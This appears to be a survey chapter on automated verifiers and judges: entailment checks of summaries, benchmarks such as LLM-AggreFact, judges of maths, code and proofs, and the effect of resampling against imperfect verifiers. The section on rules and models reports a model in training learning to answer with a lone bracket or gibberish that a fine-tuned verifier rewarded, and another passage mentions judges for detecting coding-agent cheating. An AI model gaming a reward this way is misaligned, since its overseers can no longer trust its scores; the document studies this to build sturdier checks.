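HallDetect follows the usual steps, starting with a language model that splits the text into short claims that each state one fact. The invoice summary contains two, "The total is 108.00" and "Payment is due 30 days after the invoice date". Splitting makes a wrong claim easier to spot among correct ones, but it can also lose meaning. If a summary says that a customer returned a coat because it leaked, the claims "the customer returned the coat" and "the coat leaked" leave out the reason, so a wrong reason would pass. Oukelmoun and colleagues also report that HallDetect wrongly reports contradictions when a claim contains "it" or "she" without the sentence that shows who or what the pronoun refers to.

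The verifier then needs the parts of the source that bear on each claim. HallDetect divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and compares the claim with all 31, since the evidence may be one sentence or a whole page. Other systems first search for a few relevant passages. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, ranked the sentences of scientific abstracts by their similarity in meaning to the claim and the words they shared with it. For 56% of claims, the top sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence, and for 94%, the top five included at least one such sentence. For the other 6%, the verifier received none of the marked evidence, so a more accurate verifier would have helped little.

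For each pair of passage and claim, an entailment classifier produces three probabilities that add up to 1, one per label. HallDetect combines them as follows:

score = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

Each maximum is taken over all the passages, so the two can come from different passages. The table applies this to the invoice summary with made-up probabilities. Each cell gives P(entailment), then P(contradiction), and the remaining probability is for neutral.

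| Passage in the invoice | "The total is 108.00" | "Payment is due 30 days after the invoice date" |
|---|---|---|
| "Total including 8% tax: 108.00" | 0.97, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| "Payment is due 30 days after delivery" | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.55 |
| "Invoice date: 3 May" | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.02 |
| Score | 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95 | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts the total and rejects the payment date. But the two payment sentences differ only in their last few words, so a weaker classifier might put entailment at 0.80 and contradiction at 0.10. The wrong claim would pass with a score of 0.70. If every passage is neutral toward the claim, both maxima are low and the score is close to zero, so the verifier rejects the claim as unsupported.

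A verifier that scores each claim must still combine the scores into one verdict on the whole text, and an average can hide an error. If a summary has nine claims that score 0.95 and one that scores −0.25, the average is 0.83. HallDetect instead flags the whole text if any claim scores zero or less. If all the scores are positive, it takes their geometric mean, which is more sensitive to one low score than an ordinary average is.

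This rule rarely passes a summary with unsupported content, but it often flags summaries that are fine. On a set of news summaries, HallDetect flagged 96% to 100% of those with unsupported content, depending on which language model split them into claims. Between 36% and 42% of the summaries it flagged were fine. The same classifier, run once on the whole article and summary, found only 52% of the bad summaries, but only 17% of its flags were wrong. On summaries of dialogue, more than three-quarters of HallDetect's flags were wrong.

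### When the formula ignores neutral

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues combined scores in a way that almost eliminated one of the labels. They tested a classifier on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, each labelled "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The classifier scored five retrieved sentences separately for each claim. Their program weighted the probabilities by each sentence's relevance, added them up, and calculated

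support share = entailment / (entailment + contradiction)

A claim counted as supported if this share was at least 0.52, as contradicted if it was at most 0.48, and as "not enough evidence" if it fell in between.

The researchers sensibly left out the neutral probabilities, because if one sentence clearly supports a claim and the other four are about something else, four neutral scores would outweigh the one that matters. But when none of the sentences settles the claim, the verdict depends on very small probabilities. For one claim that lacked evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. The remaining 3% was split about 55 to 45 in favour of entailment, so the program returned "support".

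The pipeline mislabelled 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted. For 61.5% of the 978, over 90% of the weighted probability was neutral. HallDetect's formula would probably have rejected many of these claims, because it doesn't divide by the small non-neutral remainder. The researchers had chosen their formula and threshold using 166 claims that were all either supported or contradicted. "Not enough evidence" was always a wrong answer for those claims, so testing on them couldn't reveal the problem.

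The formula may not be the only cause. All 1,025 claims came from CliniFact, a clinical dataset, and the classifier processed each sentence separately. On the other dataset, SciFact, the classifier labelled 74% of claims correctly, about the same as three small language models that received all five sentences together. One of these models, Qwen3 8B, correctly labelled 96% of the claims that lacked evidence, but it also labelled 34% of the supported claims as lacking evidence.

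### From SummaC to LLM-AggreFact

Researchers originally trained entailment classifiers on pairs of single sentences, so the classifiers performed poorly on whole documents. SummaC (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by comparing every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the article. Its simplest version kept the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged those scores. But a summary sentence often combines facts from several places in an article, so no single article sentence entails it.

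MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained small models on GPT-4-generated examples that included subtle factual errors and claims needing several sentences of evidence. *GauntletScore* (2026) credits this work with showing that a small model could match GPT-4 at checking claims against documents.

The MiniCheck team also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of documents and claims with human labels. It now has eleven datasets, which include news summaries, meeting summaries and claims from Wikipedia. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, calculated for each dataset and then averaged:

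balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) / 2

A verifier that guesses scores 50%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports these results on the benchmark's 29,300 test examples:

| Verifier | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ThinknCheck-1B | Small model trained for the task | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Small model trained for the task | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted language model | 77.2% |
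| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 75.3% |

ThinknCheck-1B has a billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%.

A pass from one verifier can be much stronger evidence than a pass from another with the same balanced accuracy. A verifier that accepts 95% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones scores 77.5%, and so does one that accepts 60% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported ones. A pass from the first multiplies the odds of support by about 2.4, while a pass from the second multiplies them by 12.

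The newest general models may not do much better. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark. Astra scored 73.8% at low reasoning effort and 74.1% at high effort, while Jev, a verifier that doesn't generate text, scored 73.3%. With so few claims, these differences mean little. The set-up may also have lowered the scores, since MiniCheck scored 61.6% in the same test but has a published score of 75.0% on another part of the benchmark.

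Astra accepted 13% to 14% of the unsupported claims. Combined with its balanced accuracy, this suggests that it also rejected more than a third of the supported ones, although the two figures may average over the datasets differently. If this estimate is right, the odds that a claim is supported are four to five times as high after a pass from Astra.

Errors in the human labels also make small differences between verifiers' scores hard to interpret. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that wrong labels and ambiguous examples can substantially change how verifiers rank. On the ambiguous examples, the strongest models scored below smaller ones. A gap of one or two points on LLM-AggreFact is therefore a weak reason to prefer one verifier to another.

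### Small classifiers and prompted language models

A small classifier takes little compute and gives the same verdict each time. The one in HallDetect has 435 million parameters, fits in less than a gigabyte of graphics memory and needs at most 31 passes per claim. A prompted language model takes more compute, but it can read several passages together and follow instructions about what counts as support. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, adding examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models tested, and OpenAI's o1 with examples had the best overall score, ahead of MiniCheck.

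The two kinds of verifier tend to make different errors when the evidence is incomplete. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,625 claims that each need several pieces of evidence, and gave verifiers either all of the evidence or only part of it. The table shows the share of claims accepted in two of the four datasets. A good verifier would accept nearly all the claims with full evidence and almost none of those with partial evidence.

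| Verifier | Science facts, all evidence | Science facts, part | Wikipedia claims, all evidence | Wikipedia claims, part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-xlarge (classifier) | 87.1% | 20.6% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 65.6% | 68.4% | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 32.1% | 44.2% | 2.8% |

Across all four datasets, 84% to 97% of the claims that the two classifiers accepted were supported, but they accepted only 35% to 87% of the supported claims. Cheng and colleagues think that the language models filled gaps in the evidence with background knowledge. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the claim that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer when the only evidence was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.

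Some of these errors would hardly matter to a reader. The full evidence for that claim includes the statement that a hemisphere is a kind of place, which nobody would expect a source to state. The errors matter more when someone checks a citation, because the cited page has to contain the fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception to the division between classifiers and language models, since it was as strict as the classifier on the Wikipedia claims and missed even more of the supported ones. All the language models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

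*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) found that most of the seven language models it tested had a confident view on more than 80% of the claims before they received any evidence. The risk that a model will judge a claim from memory instead of the source is probably greatest for well-known facts. A model may have memorised a famous author's birth date and accept it even if the cited page doesn't mention it, whereas it has no prior knowledge of when a particular supplier's invoice is due.

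### Close matches and comparisons

A passage can be about the right subject but less specific than the claim. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that a model answers by searching several times and combining the results. Its verifier, also called StepGap, uses a language model to find a relevant quotation and an entailment classifier to compare the quotation with the claim. On 13 questions, the model's final answer was wrong but StepGap found no fault in any step. In six of these, the evidence was less specific than the claim. For example, a passage might give only a person's birth year when the claim gives the full date.

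An entailment verifier can reject a correct comparison if it checks each source passage separately. For example, determining which of two people died later requires both dates of death, which often come from different passages. Neither passage entails the answer by itself. The verifier can avoid this error by checking the answer against both passages together. Alternatively, a program can extract the dates and compare them.

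General-purpose verifiers did poorly on these questions. Annotators found a gap between the evidence and the claim in 59% of the 181 steps, so a flag placed at random would be right 59% of the time. Flags from the two general-purpose verifiers, MiniCheck and an entailment classifier, were right 61% and 63% of the time, so they added little information. StepGap's flags were right 71% of the time. With so few steps, the differences are uncertain.

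It can also be unclear how much background knowledge a verifier should use. One question in the study asked how many passengers an airline in Whitehorse, Canada, had handled in 2012, and the evidence was that the terminal had handled 294,000. A language model called this a contradiction because a terminal isn't an airline. StepGap's classifier called it entailment, and Ji and colleagues agreed, since only one commercial airline operates from the terminal. But that fact isn't in the quotation, so a strict verifier would label it neutral.

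### Negation, numbers and reported speech

A verifier may mistake a negative claim for a contradiction when the source covers only a special case. In one of de Paiva and colleagues' examples, the source says a result is known to hold under a certain condition, and the claim says the result isn't known to hold. Both can be true, because the claim is about the general case. Some models ignored the condition and answered "contradiction". The same mistake could happen with a shop policy. If the source says "Refunds are automatic for orders under 50", the claim "Refunds on sale items are not automatic" doesn't contradict it unless the sale item cost less than 50.

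Verifiers can have trouble with numbers even when no arithmetic is needed. The mathematicians in the study agreed that working through "numerous examples" entails working through two, but the models didn't classify this as entailment. Other claims require a calculation that the source doesn't show. If an invoice gives only a total of 108.00 and a tax rate of 8%, it follows that the tax is 8.00, but a verifier has to do the division to confirm this.

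Reported speech is a problem because a source can contain a claim without confirming it. "The supplier says the goods arrived on 3 May" supports the claim that the supplier said so, but not that the goods arrived that day. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, tested whether models could tell if a sentence asserts a statement it contains. In early experiments, the models were right only about 65% of the time, so the researchers stopped relying on them for this step.

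*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests in which language models deferred to a doctor's authority instead of weighing conflicting evidence, such as a test result. The models also accepted that a treatment had caused an outcome when the source reported only that one followed the other. They usually knew the relevant medical facts but applied them incorrectly. More specific instructions, with a separate procedure for each kind of reasoning, raised scores by up to 42 percentage points, though the test had only 20 examples of each kind.

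### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can score well on a dataset without comparing the claim with its source. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the claims alone. It chose the correct label out of three for about 67% of the claims in SNLI and 53% of those in MultiNLI, two widely used datasets. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

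People who were asked to write claims contradicting a source often used words such as "nobody" or "never". A classifier trained on their claims can learn that negation usually means contradiction, which makes it unreliable on correct summaries that contain the word "not".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found a different shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They wrote test pairs in which the claim reuses the source's words but changes the meaning. For example, "The supplier was paid by the shop" doesn't entail "The supplier paid the shop". Classifiers trained on MultiNLI mostly accepted such claims. The claim with the wrong payment date is a similar case, because it shares most of its words with the correct claim.

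HallDetect and Lakshmi Narayanan et al. both use classifiers trained on MultiNLI and later datasets. De Paiva et al. report that, on their mathematical sentences, current language models were less prone than earlier systems to guess the label from the claim alone. This result doesn't rule out shortcuts based on words the claim shares with the source.

A developer can look for shortcuts with a version of mutation testing, changing one detail in each of several summaries known to be correct, such as "delivery" to "the invoice date", and counting how many altered summaries the verifier still accepts. The developer can also run the verifier without the source. If it still accepts many of the claims, the source isn't determining its verdict.

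### When to use an entailment verifier

Entailment verifiers are most useful when the source states the answer in different words, as with paraphrases, summaries and citations. An exact comparison would reject almost all of these. For a citation, the source should be only the cited page, so that a pass means that page supports the sentence.

Entailment verifiers can also check whether a document meets a written requirement. If a shop requires every supplier contract to state a payment deadline, the verifier can treat the contract as the source and test the claim "This contract states a payment deadline". Requirements that forbid something are harder to check, because no single passage can show that a contract has no automatic renewal clause. The verifier has to search the whole contract, and if it misses such a clause, it will treat the clause as absent.

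Ordinary code is more reliable for calculations than an entailment verifier or a language model. Either model can extract the amounts from the text, but code should add them up. Checking a claim about how a program behaves also requires running the program. Suppose the documentation for the shop's discount function says that orders of 100 get 10% off, but the function charges the full price. An entailment verifier would correctly report that the documentation supports the claim, and only running the function would show the error.

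Long chains of evidence are risky because a verifier's errors can build up. Suppose a conclusion depends on five supported claims, and the verifier accepts 90% of supported claims. If its errors are independent, it accepts all five only 59% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent, since similar wording can cause the same error in several claims.

A good benchmark score may also not carry over to an unfamiliar subject. ThinknCheck-1B fell from 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact to 64.7% on SciFact's scientific claims, and MiniCheck-7B fell from 77.4% to 50.0%, the same as guessing. A score of exactly 50.0% could mean that MiniCheck gave nearly every claim the same verdict or that the researchers ran it incorrectly. ThinknCheck's developers reported the figure, so it needs independent confirmation.

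Anyone using a verifier in a new field should first test it on labelled claims from that field and measure separately how often it accepts supported and unsupported ones. A small sample can reveal a serious problem, but a precise estimate needs more claims. If the verifier accepts 10 of 100 unsupported claims, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

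## Models that judge answers, code and proofs

Unlike a summary, a new maths solution or patch usually has no source text that settles whether it is right. A model that judges one may have an answer key to compare it with, or only the question and the output.

### Four designs

The coat costs 108 including 8% tax. A model asked for the price before tax works out 108 − 8 = 100 and answers "one hundred", which is correct even though the method is wrong. The table shows what information each of four judge designs has available.

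| Design | What it reads | What it returns | Could it catch the wrong method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comparison | The final answer, the key and often the question | Same or different | No, it never receives the working |
| Scoring classifier | The question and the solution | A score or a bare verdict | Yes, but it wouldn't say where the fault is |
| Reasoning judge | The question and the solution | A written analysis, then a verdict | Yes |
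| Step grader | The question and each step in turn | A score for every step | Yes, it could mark down "108 − 8" |

Developers can also combine these designs. A judge that compares an answer with a key can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or return only the verdict.

None of these judges runs anything unless its developer gives it a tool, such as a Python interpreter. If a judge without one writes "substituting x = 3 gives 0", it has predicted the result of the calculation, and the prediction may be wrong.

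Step graders, also called process reward models, give the most detailed verdicts, but someone has to label the steps they learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known training set for step graders, are wrong. They also describe a study in which researchers trained a model to score well with a step grader. Rephrasing the model's solutions removed 43% of the gain in its score, so the grader had been rewarding wording as well as logic.

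### Rules, models and both together

The most complete comparison of answer checkers is by Huang and colleagues, whose figures for rule-based checkers appeared above. They took 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets and collected two model responses to each problem. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing them with the answer key. Two people who labelled a sample of 1,000 examples agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

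The rule-based checkers rarely accepted a wrong answer, but they differed in how many correct ones they missed. On responses from one strong model, the simplest checker, which mostly compared strings, recognised 86% of the correct answers, while two checkers that can interpret LaTeX recognised 92% and 93%. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the three recognised only 35% to 58%.

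The researchers then tested language models on the same maths responses, both alone and in a hybrid with the rules. In the hybrid, as with TinyV, the model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. The table's percentages are averages over the four datasets. The last column gives the average benchmark score of a model trained on rewards from the hybrid or, in the first row, from the rules alone.

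| Verifier | Correct answers accepted, alone | Correct answers accepted, in the hybrid | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (math-verify) | 93% | | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general model | 76% | 96% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 91% | 97% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, fine-tuned, writes reasoning | 97% | 99% | 57.0 |
| xVerify-3B, fine-tuned, gives only a verdict | 95% | 98% | Not reported |

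In every case, at least 97% of the accepted answers were correct. The small general model missed about a quarter of the correct answers when used alone, so models weren't always more accurate than rules. Huang and colleagues think small models overthink simple cases. Rules handle those cases well, so combining rules with a model worked better than using either alone.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0 before training. Training with the rules alone raised its score to 55.0, and adding the small general model raised it to 57.3 but took 25.7% more training time. These final scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so differences of a point or less probably mean little. On general science questions, a hybrid raised the score from 41.4 to 45.0.

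Fine-tuning helped the small verifier recover more of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, 62% instead of 49%. But after about 450 iterations of training Qwen2.5-7B with it, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers got worse. The model had learned to answer with a single bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 35.9 on the science questions, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

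To find out which other verifiers had this weakness, the researchers wrote 13 kinds of worthless answers for 471 problems. For six representative kinds, the fine-tuned small model accepted 10.6% to 35.0% of the answers, while xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1%. xVerify-3B was also reliable in training, where its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The researchers argue that an answer can mislead a judge while it writes out its reasoning, and that a judge that gives only a verdict avoids this because it writes no intermediate text.

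This is reasonable evidence for preferring verdict-only judges in training, but it comes from one such judge. Judges that write out their reasoning weren't always exploited. The general-verifier accepted over a fifth of the worthless answers of two kinds, yet training with it went well on both maths datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that, with another vulnerable judge, the model in training may have been too weak to discover the flaw. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes other judges that accept worthless responses.

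### How often judges err

The same survey collects error rates from several other studies. The last column of the table applies the likelihood ratio to them.

| Judge and task | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring classifier, on maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 |
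| A weak judge on medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 9 |
| A weak judge on science grading criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 5 |

On MATH-500, the language model wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers more often than the rule-based checker described earlier. By contrast, a pass from AceMath-7B-RM is strong evidence that a solution is correct, but the model rejects two in every five correct solutions. The wrong solutions in its test were correct ones that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, which may be easier to reject than a model's natural mistakes. The last two rows compare the judge with a panel of other language models, so the figures leave out any mistakes that the panel shared with the judge.

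### Why stronger models' mistakes get through

A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the solution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

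The comparison included only problems that each model had got wrong at least once, because the stronger model might otherwise have failed mainly on harder problems, where any judge would struggle.

They found a more likely cause in the solutions themselves. Weak models' wrong solutions more often contradict themselves, contain basic arithmetic errors or stop before reaching an answer. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the result reads like a correct solution. In the coat problem, 108 × 0.92 = 99.36 is a mistake of this kind. The arithmetic is right and the steps are consistent, so a judge can find the mistake only by reconsidering what the 8% refers to.

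False rejections, by contrast, depend mostly on how hard the problem is. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, the judge's own solution may be wrong, and the judge then rejects a correct response because it doesn't match. By another language model's assessment, GPT-4o made this mistake in 39.1% of its false rejections on a hard set of problems.

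A more capable judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, however good the judge was at solving problems. On the easiest ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges still differed by about 10 percentage points. So a model that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake in someone else's solution.

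Most of these models are small by current standards, and none is recent. Rejections also dropped, though less steeply, with judges that reason at length and with a 235-billion-parameter judge. A judge's rejection rate measured on last year's outputs is probably too high for a new model's outputs, so it is worth measuring again when the model changes.

### Reading code without running it

A model that reviews a patch reads the request and the changed code, and sometimes the surrounding files or a record of the coding agent's work. It can therefore notice faults that the tests miss. In the shop's discount function, "100 or more" in the request doesn't match `total > 100` in the code, and a reader can spot this even if no test uses an order of exactly 100. A reviewer might also notice that the code has no rule for gift cards, or that a program uses an unsafe loader for untrusted YAML files.

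Reading a patch works less well when its behaviour depends on code outside it. CodeStory's SymPy patch skipped a check whenever evaluation was off, which looks like a sensible response to an issue about that setting. A reviewer who only read the patch would have to think of an imaginary coordinate, and know that SymPy previously did not accept one, to see the mistake. Calling the function once with an imaginary coordinate shows that the patched code accepts it.

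Models can be good at reviewing code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as a model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

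Other judges only predict whether the code is correct. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, the 2026 study that screened CoderEval for faulty tests, trained small models to do this. They did better than an older model that had also learned from the results of running code. R2E-Gym, a training environment for coding agents, combines such a judge with tests. However, a judge trained on test results learns to predict whether code will pass, and its training data labels a wrong patch as correct whenever the tests missed the mistake.

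Performance also depends on how narrow the question is. The voting models in *SWE-ABS* only had to decide whether two versions of a program behave alike, and people nearly always agreed with their votes. Detecting cheating by a coding agent is more open-ended. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on artificial examples in which a language model scored 0.45 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Giving it ten runs to compare raised the score to 0.63, but it scored 0.4 at best on cheating that showed only in the meaning of the code.

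False alarms are easier to live with when a reviewer's complaint counts only if a test confirms it, as in TestJack.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

A program cannot execute a proof written in English, and a translation into Lean might not mean the same thing as the original. Researchers have therefore tried to train or prompt models to grade proofs as an examiner would.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' marks match experts' marks. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that the marking scheme penalises, such as a lemma used without justification. This produced 48 solutions, each worth 0 to 7 points. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

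The researchers measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.76. Under standard prompting, no model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

Most of the models for which the paper gives detailed results were too generous. Each model marked every proof 16 times, and its most common mark counted. On a seven-point scale, marks from Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5 averaged 1.4 to 2.2 points too high, while those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash were about 0.6 points too low. Using the most common mark improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt, so most of the errors were ones that a model made repeatedly.

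These results cover only six problems, and errors in carefully damaged proofs may be harder to find than errors models make themselves. Choosing an exact mark is also harder than deciding whether a proof is acceptable. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested the simpler decision and found that the best cheap open-weight judges matched leading models at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring several judgements to be unanimous made acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. IMO-GradingBench, a 2025 benchmark for automatic graders, uses a task between these two, with a grading prompt that sorts proofs into four categories.

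DeepSeek trained its own grader to work without a reference solution. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe it, experts scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader wrote an analysis of each proof, gave its own score and earned a reward of

1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

This formula doesn't depend on what the analysis says. If the expert gave 0.5 because of a missing case and the grader gave 0.5 because of a nonexistent algebra error, the grader still earned the full reward. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The second model's average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

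In the last two rounds of training, these models labelled new proofs without human help. Shao and colleagues say the labels aligned well with expert judgement but give no figure for the agreement. The results on problems from three competitions are better evidence. The finished system revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts, and mathematicians then marked the best ones. They judged that it had fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, and its proofs of those 20 had passed all 64 checks. For the others, the system had usually identified real faults in its own proofs. So 64 checks by a specially trained grader that find no fault can be good evidence that a proof is correct, at least on competition problems, while one check by an ordinary prompted model is much weaker evidence.

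### Why a fluent justification adds little

An explanation can make a judge's verdict seem more trustworthy without adding independent evidence for it, because the same model produces both and a single misunderstanding can shape both. For example, a judge might try to remove 8% tax from the coat's price of 108 by taking 8% off. It would then reject the correct answer of 100 and explain, clearly and confidently, that the price should be 99.36.

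Models can also argue for almost any verdict. MABGrader, a method from Ospanov and colleagues, uses this ability by having a model write eight justifications for each proof, one for every mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates them over several rounds to choose one. Comparing the justifications this way raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts from 0.45 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at about 0.66. At least seven of the eight justifications support a wrong mark, so one read alone may be misleading.

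A judge's verdict is especially weak evidence when the judge shares the mistake it is supposed to catch. When DeepSeek's proof writer had to prove a theorem and assess the proof in one response, it tended to call its proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Zhou and colleagues describe a more extreme case with three-option questions. A judge that always settles on a wrong option will reject every correct response and accept wrong responses that chose the same option, and it may explain both decisions well. If it rejects half of the wrong responses, its balanced accuracy is 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard reasoning questions, some real judges scored below 50%.

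A judge's justification is useful when it contains something that can be checked without the judge. Suppose a coat costs 108 including 8% tax, and a judge says it cost 99.36 before tax. Adding 8% to 99.36 gives 107.31, so the judge is wrong. Similarly, a code reviewer can name an input for someone to run, and a proof grader can point to a step that divides by x and give x = 0 as a case to check. The result of the check is the evidence, and it counts just as much if the explanation was badly written.

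## What happens when outputs are selected or trained against a verifier

Developers also use a verifier's verdicts to choose among a model's attempts, guide its revisions and train it. All three procedures treat a wrong output that passes the same as a correct one, so each can make false positives more common than they are among single attempts.

### Trying again until something passes

The verifier in the first worked example accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right on 5% of its attempts at a task, 14.25% of its attempts pass (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10). As before, only one in three of those is right.

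If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes or it has made *N* attempts, the chance that it submits a correct answer is

1/3 × (1 − 0.8575^*N*)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes. Only that part depends on *N*.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | Something passes | The model submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% | 26% |
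| 50 | 92% | Nearly 100% | 33% |

After 50 attempts the model has very probably written a correct answer, but an answer that passes the verifier still has only a one-third chance of being correct. With a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker working on a faithful formal statement, every passing answer would be correct and extra attempts would keep helping.

The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and equally likely to be right, and that the verifier's errors are independent too. It doesn't work with a model's average success rate over many tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 27% of its attempts right on problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost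 never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

### The limit on repeated sampling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a verifier with false positives limits the accuracy resampling can reach, however much computing is used. They had models attempt each HumanEval and MBPP task at least 50 times, used the original tests as the verifier, and checked the passing programs with EvalPlus's larger test suites. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some models, a program that had passed was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o's accuracy. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

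Extra attempts can also do harm when wrong answers are costly. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks, on which each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and 50 hard ones, on which the chance is 5%. With the same verifier, the expected results are:

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 51 | 20 | 31 |
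| 50 | 62 | 38 | 24 |

The model finishes most easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where two in three passing answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is four attempts, even ignoring the compute used.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some model families than for others, which the researchers couldn't explain. They tested only programming tasks with tests written by people.

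*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends this result by deriving a general version of the formula that allows for tasks of different difficulty, several models and repeated calls to the same verifier. It also reports that stronger models have higher false positive rates on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong.

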